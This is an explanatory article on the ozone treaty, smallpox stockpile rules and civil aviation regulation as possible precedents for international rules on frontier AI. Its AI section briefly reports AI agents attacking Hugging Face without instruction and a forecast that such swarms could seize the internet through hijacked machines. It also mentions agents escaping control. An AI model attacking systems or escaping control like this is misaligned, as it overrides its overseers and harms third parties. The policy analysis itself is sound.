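# The ozone layer, smallpox stockpiles and civil aviation as precedents for the international regulation of AI

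## What are the three cases, and what would make them precedents for AI?

The Montreal Protocol, the confinement of the smallpox virus and the safety rules of civil aviation are arrangements through which nearly all governments jointly control something dangerous. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether states should regulate the most capable AI systems internationally. The three cases come up in this debate because people on all sides want to know whether similar regulation has worked before.

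### The three regimes

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which sits high in the atmosphere and screens out ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers had put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s. Fickling (2023) explains in *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown* that these gases broke up in the upper atmosphere and set off a chain reaction that destroyed ozone. The treaty took effect in 1989 and requires member states to cut their production and use of the listed chemicals on a fixed timetable, in most cases to zero apart from a few exemptions. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and according to Delfi's *Raķešu industrija var pabojāt vēsturē spožāko klimata politikas uzvaru*, it was the first UN treaty to be ratified universally.

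Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it, and about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, ended its natural spread in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, declared the disease eradicated. Laboratories still had samples of variola, the virus that causes it, which they then destroyed or handed over. Since the mid-1980s the Assembly has allowed only two sites to hold the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and scientists there need the WHO's approval for research on it. There is no smallpox treaty, so these rules rest on the Assembly's resolutions. Almost every state belongs to the WHO, although the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave.

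Civil aviation differs from the other two cases because governments wanted more of the dangerous activity. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago in late 1944 and agreed a convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It began work in 1947 and is now a UN agency. The danger is a crash, and many crashes stem from confusion when a crew that learned one country's signals and procedures has to land under another's. ICAO's member states agree standards and recommended practices for pilots' licences, air traffic control, weather reports and other matters, now set out in 19 technical annexes to the convention. A state must adopt each standard or report that it departs from it. National regulators, not ICAO, license the airlines and punish offenders. Wordliczek's *It's time to set up a global regulatory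 regime for AI* counted 193 member states in April 2023, as many as the UN has.

The three regimes place very different burdens on those they regulate. The Montreal Protocol requires an industry to replace one product with another that does the same job, as when refrigerator makers switched away from CFCs. The smallpox rules restrict access to a virus that hardly anyone outside a few laboratories has a lawful use for, so most states gave up nothing they would miss. Aviation regulators grant conditional permission to an industry that carries about five billion passengers a year and is widely expected to grow. Airlines have their own reasons to want the rules, since few people will board a plane they think is unsafe.

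### Basic concepts

Political scientists use the word *regime* for the treaties, bodies, rules and habits by which states govern an issue together. A word broader than "treaty" is needed to cover the smallpox case. A *party* to a treaty is a state that has agreed to be bound by it, and any other state is a non-party.

A *free rider* is a state that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If every country but one stops making CFCs, the ozone layer mostly recovers over that country too, and its factories have the remaining market to themselves. Every country faces this temptation, so agreements of this kind can fail even when all the signatories want the result. One remedy is *verification*, in which others check that a party keeps its promise. How hard this is depends on the promise: it is much easier to check whether a state has passed a law than whether a laboratory has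 kept a single vial of smallpox.

Compliance and effectiveness are easily confused. *Compliance* is whether states do what the rules require, and *effectiveness* is how much better the outcome is than it would have been without the rules. Suppose that ten states each release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, and that a cheaper substitute already on its way to market would cut each state's releases to 70 tonnes within five years without a treaty. The states sign a treaty that caps releases at 80 tonnes each, and five years later each releases 70. All ten have complied, but the treaty has had no effect, because the total would have been 700 tonnes anyway. If the cap were instead 40 tonnes and every state got down only to 50, none would have complied, but total releases would be 200 tonnes a year lower than without the treaty.

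Effectiveness is the harder of the two to measure because it requires estimating what would have happened without the agreement. Fickling cites a 2021 analysis of the Montreal Protocol, which estimated that without the treaty the United States alone would have had 443 million more cases of skin cancer by 2100, 2.3 million of them fatal. That estimate depends on what the modellers assumed governments and manufacturers would otherwise have done. If some of them would have stopped using CFCs anyway, the treaty is responsible for only part of the benefit.

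### Why some people want international rules for frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities. Few organisations can build such systems, because training one takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes China as the only country besides the United States with real capability at the frontier.

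Some AI developers now ask for restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American developer, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He listed among the risks a loss of human control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and earlier that year a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) from the rival company OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, and he has a commercial stake in the response to it. David Sacks, a former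 White House adviser on AI, regards the pleas for government intervention as requests for protection from competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

Even if the dangers are real, *international* rules need a further argument, since most dangerous products are managed with national ones. One reason for them is that harm from AI crosses borders easily. People on one continent can run a model that a company trained on another, and agents that escape control can spread between countries. The other reason is competition, which creates a sharper form of the free-rider problem. The physicist Oh, in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. There would be little problem if every developer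 accepted limits and kept to them, but each fears that a competitor will break the agreement and build a far more powerful model, so each carries on. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that governance below the national level falls short when the rewards for harmful conduct outweigh the disapproval it brings. A national law can change those rewards for companies in one country, but it does nothing about the same race between companies in two countries, or between the two governments.

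None of this shows that international rules would work. Just Security points out that there is no credible way to verify developers' claims about their models' capabilities, training runs or safety measures. Amodei himself puts global coordination last among his three steps and wants it only "to the extent this is possible". The American government rejects centralised control altogether, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in autumn 2026.

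### Who cites the three cases

Most people who look for a model start with nuclear weapons. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Others soon suggested different models, including ICAO, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), which judged that the search for a single institution had faded within the year. The other cases are attractive partly because people are dissatisfied with the nuclear comparison. Regroup Playbook objects that nuclear inspectors monitor scarce physical materials and state-run plants, whereas AI is software that people can easily copy, modify and send abroad.

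Wordliczek argued for aviation as a precedent in spring 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI experiments. He thought a pause was too blunt. ICAO appealed to him because it brings together very different kinds of government and aims both to develop an industry and to keep it safe. That August, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed a scheme, modelled on ICAO and similar bodies for shipping and finance, in which an international organisation would certify that whole jurisdictions meet minimum standards for advanced AI. Trager (2026) was still arguing for such a body in December 2026, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*.

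People who want AI development stopped rather than supervised need a different precedent. Aaron Scher, who has proposed a treaty to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), cites the Montreal Protocol in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026. He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, but his proposal is closer in form to the smallpox rules, since both aim to prevent almost everyone from possessing something. The comparison with smallpox is limited because the virus was already held in known freezers, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

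The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) rejects the whole approach, using electricity as its precedent. Electricity was dangerous in 1900 and still is, but the article argues that a Department of Electricity set up then to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters would have failed because the job was too complex. Separate building codes and product rules worked better. By the same reasoning, it concludes, no single national or transnational agency should regulate AI in all its uses. This is a good argument against a regulator for everything that contains AI, but a weaker one against rules for a handful of frontier systems, which Scher and Miotti have in mind. The article itself opposes a moratorium on AI development "unless we give credence to apocalyptic fears", so much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous the systems are, which history cannot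 settle.

### Three meanings of "precedent"

People who call one of these regimes a precedent may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that international regulation of a dangerous technology is *possible*, and one example is enough to establish it. Scher uses his examples this way. He says that what his treaty would require has "been done before to some extent", and he warns his audience not to conclude that it is normal or that all will be well. Even this claim needs to specify what proved possible. Axios' *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* maintained in May 2023 that the world has never regulated a dangerous field without a catastrophe to prompt it. The ozone case only partly fits that rule. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the treaty, so governments had visible damage to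 react to, but nobody could point to a mass of victims. Anyone who wants AI rules in place before a disaster needs a precedent for *early* action, which the mere fact that states have cooperated does not provide.

A bolder claim is that regulation of AI is *likely to succeed*. Three successes alone cannot show this, because people picked them for having succeeded. They are consistent with three successes in four attempts or in three hundred. Estimating the odds requires counting failures and half-failures too, such as the UN's talks on conduct in cyberspace, which began in 2004 and have produced eleven norms, all voluntary. It also requires asking whether the successes were unusually easy. If CFCs were phased out quickly because a few firms made them and had substitutes to sell, their phase-out is weak evidence about a technology without those advantages. A person can accept that a treaty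 on AI is possible and still think its chances are poor.

The remaining claim is that a particular design can be copied. Schwab, in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the Montreal Protocol's trade measures against non-members and suggests conditions on market access as the equivalent for AI. Trager wants to copy the way ICAO and its sister bodies judge governments rather than inspect companies. A regime's overall success or failure doesn't settle whether its design is worth copying, because a failed treaty may contain one good mechanism and a successful treaty may owe its success to something else. A ban on trade with non-members, for instance, puts pressure only on those that need the trade.

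How closely AI must resemble an older case depends on what the comparison is used for. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that such comparisons can supply concepts, give warnings and widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Transferring a policy directly does require a close likeness. Schwab's other recommendation, legally binding thresholds for AI capabilities, shows why this is difficult. She models the thresholds on the specific, measurable indicators that scientists gave the ozone negotiators, but concedes that the speed of AI development has made such benchmarks hard to set. By contrast, the negotiators in 1987 could list chemicals by their formulas, which do not change.

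## How was the ozone treaty built?

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a hypothesis in atmospheric chemistry. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs release chlorine in the upper atmosphere, where one chlorine atom can break up many ozone molecules in turn. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2007), cites an earlier estimate, from 1971, that a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer each year.

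### From the hypothesis to the phase-out

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, and it reacted first. American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential uses, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. Sunstein thinks the change came easily because people can picture skin cancer and giving up spray cans is hardly a sacrifice.

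European governments refused to follow the United States in banning aerosols. They thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. American enthusiasm faded after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983 the United States changed course and asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The resulting stalemate lasted through 1984.

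The negotiators could not agree on cuts, so they settled for a framework. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to cooperate and to develop common measures later, but it did not require any cuts. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a small group of Nordic and North American officials known as the Toronto Group also proposed an accompanying resolution. It called for negotiations on a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, that would contain the controls.

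In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. The "ozone hole" was far larger than scientists had expected, and it gave the public a memorable image. In 1986 a review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone.

Serious bargaining began that December. The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict controls. The European Community would accept only a freeze. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), met privately with the most difficult delegations and based his own proposals on what they told him. More than sixty countries came to the final conference in Montreal, and on 16 September 1987 they agreed on a 50% cut, roughly halfway between the American and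 European positions.

The parties soon went much further, agreeing in London in 1990 to end CFC production and use by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward. Developed countries completed their phase-out by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

### What the signatories did not know

Ministers signed the treaty in Montreal in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon recalls, in an account by the International Science Council (2022), that aircraft were still measuring ozone-depleting compounds over the Antarctic during the signing. NASA's Ozone Trends Panel named CFCs as the hole's primary cause in 1988.

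The extent of the harm and the cost of preventing it were also uncertain. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured strict controls and the Office of Management and Budget opposed them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. The 50% cut was a diplomatic compromise, although some evidence at the time suggested that it would leave only minimal ozone depletion.

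The signatories acknowledged that their knowledge was limited. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) describes the controls as "precautionary measures" and names the elimination of the substances as the "ultimate objective". The treaty therefore had to impose a definite cut and make that cut easy to change when better evidence arrived.

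### How the treaty counts chemicals

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons (bromine compounds with commercial and military uses). It set a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. For halons, it set only a freeze, starting in 1992.

Each limit applies to a country's *consumption*, which the treaty defines in an unusual way:

consumption = production + imports − exports

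Under the treaty, a country's consumption of a chemical is the amount it adds to its supply in a year, whether or not anyone has used it yet. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without tracking millions of refrigerators. Gas inside a finished product does not count as an import or export, so a country that fills refrigerators with CFCs for export must count the gas as its own consumption. The treaty limits production separately, with a small extra allowance so that producing countries can supply developing countries.

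The chemicals differ in how much ozone they destroy, so the treaty multiplies each tonnage by a weight, the substance's *ozone-depleting potential*. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The limit applies to the weighted total for all five CFCs, so a country can choose which to cut first. But it cannot offset extra halons with fewer CFCs, because halons form a separate group.

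Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. It imports 100 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11.

- Production is 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 weighted tonnes.
- Imports are 100 × 0.8 = 80.
- Exports are 300 × 1.0 = 300.
- Consumption is 1,400 + 80 − 300 = 1,180.

From 1993, the 1987 text no longer let a country subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. If 100 of the 300 exported tonnes go to a non-party, the country can subtract only 200, and its consumption rises to 1,280 weighted tonnes although its factories have made the same amount. If its consumption in 1986 was 1,500, the 20% cut limits it to 1,200. It complies if all its customers are parties but exceeds the limit if the buyer of those 100 tonnes is not, so exporting to non-parties uses up an allowance that its own industries need.

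### Trade with non-parties

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined it. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from these non-parties. The parties then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-parties too, unless they objected to the list. They also had to consider whether to restrict imports of goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Governments promised not to subsidise exports of CFC plants and equipment to non-parties.

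A country outside the treaty could be exempted from these restrictions if a meeting of the parties found that it was obeying the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. The restrictions were meant to put pressure on countries that kept using CFCs freely, and the exemption allowed a country with political objections to signing to keep trading.

The parties later tightened the rules. Under the 1987 text, from 1993 developing countries could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Industrial countries still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. The current text, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes as *Article 4*, bans such exports by every party. It also treats a country as a non-party for a particular chemical if the country has not accepted the controls on that chemical. A party can therefore lose its trade in a chemical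 added later if it does not accept the new controls.

### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their demand was growing. A treaty that left them out might only have moved production from rich countries to poor ones. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of the world's CFCs, and they saw no reason to give up refrigeration on the same timetable as those countries.

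The compromise allowed a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person to delay each step by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. The limit left plenty of room for consumption to grow, since a country of 100 million people could consume up to 30,000 weighted tonnes a year.

More time did not cover the cost of new equipment, and the 1987 text promised only to "facilitate" aid. The London Amendment of 1990 committed richer parties to meet the *agreed incremental costs* of compliance through what became the Multilateral Fund. An incremental cost is an extra expense that the treaty causes. If a manufacturer has to alter its production line to use a different coolant, the cost of the alteration is incremental, but the cost of the factory it would have built anyway is not.

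The fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. According to the Stimson Center, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or allocate money without the other group's support. India had worried about depending on foreign technology, while richer governments worried about their companies' patents. The fund helped persuade India and China to join the treaty, although it did not remove those worries.

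### Changing the rules and handling breaches

The treaty requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years. Before each review, they appoint panels of experts to assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the economics. Panel members do not represent governments or companies, and they present options without recommending policies. The technology panel recruited specialists from industry because journals had not yet published much of what engineers knew about new substitutes. Those specialists could tell the parties what it was practical to ban, although some of their employers had a financial stake in the answer.

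The parties can act on these reviews through an *adjustment*, a change to the timetable or weight of a chemical already on the list. They must first try for consensus. Under the 1987 rules, if that failed, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting could decide, if that majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice. In London the parties used this procedure to turn the 50% cut in the original CFCs into a full phase-out.

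The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Big consumers therefore had strong influence over any tightening, but they needed an even broader coalition to cancel the cut they had already promised.

Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it, as the International Trade Centre notes in *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. States can therefore refuse new kinds of obligation, but not a faster timetable for existing ones. The list of controlled chemicals has still grown considerably, and now includes solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced earlier refrigerants, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

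The 1987 text contained no procedure for dealing with breaches and only required the parties to approve one at their first meeting. They took several years to work it out, and set up an Implementation Committee of ten parties from different regions, which examines the production and trade figures that governments must report annually. A government that expects to miss a target can say so and ask for help or more time. The committee names countries that fall short. This treatment is mild, but those countries could also face suspension and restrictions on trade.

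This system is cooperative and relies heavily on what governments report about themselves. The development agencies that carry out projects for the fund can confirm some of the figures, but the Protocol created no inspectorate to search factories. The committee can help a government that admits a problem much more easily than it can discover a problem that a government has hidden or failed to notice.

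### Why did states join?

The economist Scott Barrett gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that banning trade between parties and non-parties turned the free-rider problem into a "tipping situation", in which each country's best choice depends on how many others have already joined.

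To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country saves 10 by staying out of the treaty, because it avoids the cost of replacing CFCs, but loses 2 in trade for every country that has joined.

| Other countries in the treaty | Saving from staying out | Trade lost | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

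The country stays out if fewer than five others have joined, is indifferent at exactly five, and does better by joining if more than five have. Past that point, each new member makes staying out worse for the remaining countries, so membership grows until every country has joined. Without the trade ban, the third column would contain only zeros, and the country would stay out even if every other country joined.

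The drawback is that there are two stable outcomes, and in one of them no country joins because none wants to go first. A minimum membership rule can solve this, since a country that signs early has no obligations until enough others sign. In the example, a treaty that starts with seven members is safe to join because each member has six others alongside it. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this threshold as serving the same purpose, although the treaty includes no reason for the numbers.

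Some statistical evidence supports the theory. Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate how much their decisions influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratification by some countries caused others to follow. India's history also fits the theory. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, but the market open to non-members shrank with each ratification. But India also secured a promise of money before it joined, so its decision cannot show how much the trade threat achieved alone.

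The trade rules also worked because they were narrow. They covered the chemicals and closely related goods, and they stopped manufacturers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to members, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out. Broader sanctions are riskier. Barrett and Dannenberg modelled the use of tariffs to punish countries that don't contribute to a shared goal, and found that the scheme could fail if those countries could retaliate. In their laboratory experiment, groups coordinated more reliably when the punishment took effect only after enough players had voted for it, though they also tried it less often. In work on climate policy, Barrett has warned that potent trade restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy".

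Sunstein starts from the interests of the United States. He cites EPA estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars, that put the US cost of complying with the Protocol at $21 billion and the benefit at $3,575 billion if the world took part. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion for the same cost. On these figures the United States had no reason to free ride, and Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a standard prisoner's dilemma. He adds that many countries cut their CFCs earlier and by more than the treaty required.

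These sums depend on long-range assumptions, since they count deaths avoided up to 2165 and give a lot of weight to people not yet born. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may also have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Daniel Magraw, responding to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. But Sunstein's explanation requires only that American officials believed the treaty was a bargain, whether or not the figures were right. The estimated benefits were 170 times the costs, so even a large error need not have changed their minds.

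The United States would have gained by acting alone, but it still had reason to want a treaty, because only cooperation could prevent the damage. In the same projections, the ozone layer would have been 50% thinner by 2100 without any controls and 49% thinner with American cuts alone, because other countries' emissions would have grown. With the Protocol, the loss would have been 1.2%. Unilateral action would only have delayed the damage, though the delay would have been worth a great deal to Americans alive at the time.

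Other governments calculated differently. The Europeans initially wanted only a freeze. Many developing countries thought the cuts would cost them more than they gained, and skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. Sunstein's argument therefore explains why the most important country led, while Barrett's better explains why reluctant countries followed. They disagree about how much enforcement mattered. The early reductions that Sunstein cites do not settle this, since he concedes that countries may have made them partly because they expected the treaty.

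Neither argument explains how a 50% cut became a phase-out within three years. Charles Sabel and David Victor address this in their book *Fixing the Climate*, which the International Science Council summarises. They argue that the Protocol began with a "thin" consensus, in which negotiators agreed on little about the size of the risk and wrote provisions without much detail. Chemical companies and local regulators then had to find replacements for CFCs one use at a time. Regular monitoring and review spread the results, and the parties tightened the limits as they learned what was feasible. Sabel and Victor call this *experimentalist governance*. In their view, diplomacy mostly follows practical problem-solving and helps it along.

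The expert panels and the adjustment procedure fit this description well. Learning by trial also explains why the cost of giving up CFCs fell after 1987 as people worked on the problem, while the other two theories take that cost as given. But companies needed a reason to experiment, and the threat of regulation helped provide one. The International Science Council's own account includes penalties, trade measures and consumer alarm among the pressures on them. Trial and learning is best understood as a result of the treaty's incentives, and it probably would not have gone as far without them.

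### DuPont and the timing of substitutes

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, and its conduct is the main evidence in a dispute over whether the rules or the substitutes came first. The treaty was a harder achievement if the rules forced companies to find substitutes than if they already had them.

After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that there was "no concrete evidence" for it, and the industry ran a public relations campaign against the science. In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international freeze as a precaution, though it still denied that CFCs posed an imminent hazard. DuPont and other producers later pledged to phase out CFC production.

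One interpretation is that DuPont changed sides because it had substitutes for CFCs to sell. Jehn, summarising a 2019 study by Albrecht and Parker, writes that the big producers supported a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont was in a good position to sell them once CFCs became illegal. European officials suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed replacements. The Stimson Center reverses the order, saying that companies dropped their opposition when they saw that controls were inevitable and then researched alternatives.

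Sunstein says the reasons for the shift are unclear but suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, and defending them hurt a company's reputation. American producers also expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for new chemicals. DuPont insisted that as many countries as possible join, so that competitors could not move production to countries outside the treaty. This suggests that DuPont saw the agreement partly as protection for its own investment, but does not show that the investment had already succeeded.

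Much of the disagreement comes from treating "substitutes" and "rules" as single events. American producers began looking for replacements in the 1970s, under pressure from public concern and domestic regulation. By 1986 they had made significant progress, which apparently helped to change their position on an international agreement. But the substitutes were not yet products that every refrigerator maker could buy, and the treaty assured companies of a growing market that justified building factories. On this evidence, national rules came first, followed by promising substitutes, then industry's support for the 1987 treaty, and finally large-scale replacement.

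ICI, the company behind much of Britain's resistance, changed its position a few years after DuPont. By 1990 it saw commercial opportunities in the new chemicals, and the European Community, which in Montreal had wanted only a freeze, was asking for a clear timetable to eliminate CFCs.

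## Did the ozone treaty work, and what happened when it was broken?

By November 2026 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This figure measures compliance, so it excludes feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, which the treaty does not limit. Scientists have to look at the atmosphere to judge whether the treaty is effective.

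### The state of the ozone layer

The atmosphere has changed more slowly than industry. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. By 2025, they had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The decline is slow because CFCs and similar gases can stay in the air for decades or centuries and still leak from old building insulation and landfills, so it is not a sign of cheating. The treaty limits what countries make and trade, but not emissions from insulation that was already installed when the limits took effect.

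Scientists count the ozone layer as recovered when it returns to its 1980 level. In its 2022 report, the scientific panel projected that, if current policies remain in place, this should happen by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). American researchers now expect the Antarctic to recover slightly later, in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

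### Why one year's ozone hole proves little

The Antarctic ozone hole opens every southern spring and closes by summer. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, a year after many news reports had presented the small 2025 hole as proof that the treaty was working.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area at the height of the season | 18.7 million km² | about 25 million km² |
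| Largest area on a single day | 22.9 million km² | about 27 million km² |
| Rank in the satellite record | 14th smallest of 46 years | 7th largest of 48 years |

Weather, rather than a failure of the treaty, caused the difference in ozone loss between the Antarctic springs of 2025 and 2026. Chlorine destroys Antarctic ozone fastest in extreme cold, because clouds form in the stratosphere and speed up the reactions. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air over the continent. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere usually disturb the vortex, but in August and September 2026 they were unusually weak, so the cold lasted longer and covered a larger area. In August 2025 the vortex had been weaker than normal, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

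The change in weather between 2025 and 2026 had a larger effect on the size of the ozone hole than 25 years of falling chlorine under the treaty. The hole's mean area grew by about 6 million km² between the two years. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier, the 2025 hole would have been more than 2.6 million km² larger and the 2026 hole 2.6 to 5.2 million km² larger.

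Rankings also depend on where the record starts. NASA and NOAA ranked the 2025 hole the fifth smallest since 1992, but it was the 14th smallest in the whole satellite record, which includes years around 1980 when the hole had barely formed. Holes can also be compared by the mass of missing ozone instead of by area. WMO (2026) calculates that this mass peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was wide but not as deep as other large ones.

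Trends over many years are better evidence than any single year. Newman points out that the hole now tends to form later in the season than it did in the early 2000s, although WMO recorded a relatively early start in 2025. The steadiest indicator is the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, because the weather affects it much less than it affects the hole.

### The world avoided

Researchers simulate a world without the treaty because nobody can observe one. They run a computer model that calculates the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds together, once with the emissions expected under the treaty's controls and once with production growing as if no government had ever restricted it. They call the second run the *world avoided* and treat the difference between the two runs as the benefit of regulation.

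Newman and colleagues published the best-known simulation of this kind in 2009. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe depletion over the poles lasted all year instead of a few months. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until the early 2050s and then collapsed within about five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that now occur over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

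The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2065 is about ten times its 1987 level, but at 1.5% it is only about three times. The assumption was plausible for the 1980s, when CFC use was rising again, but the simulation extends it across several decades of visible damage to crops and skin. Governments would probably have acted at some point, as the United States already had on aerosols.

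The simulation is therefore better evidence of how dangerous unlimited CFCs would have been than of how much the treaty achieved. A fairer comparison would be with a world of scattered national bans and perhaps a later treaty, but nobody knows what those would have looked like. The treaty probably still accounts for a large share of the benefit, since the EPA projected that American cuts alone would have barely helped by 2100.

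Young and colleagues extended the method to plants in 2021. Strong ultraviolet radiation damages plants, and stunted plants take up less carbon dioxide. The researchers linked models of ozone, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, and again assumed that use of the chemicals grew without controls. By the end of the century, plants and soils in this simulation held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon than they would with the treaty. That would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and caused another 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The ranges are wide mainly because researchers are unsure how much ultraviolet radiation slows plant growth. These figures are less certain than those for ozone because no forest has ever grown under radiation as strong as the model predicts.

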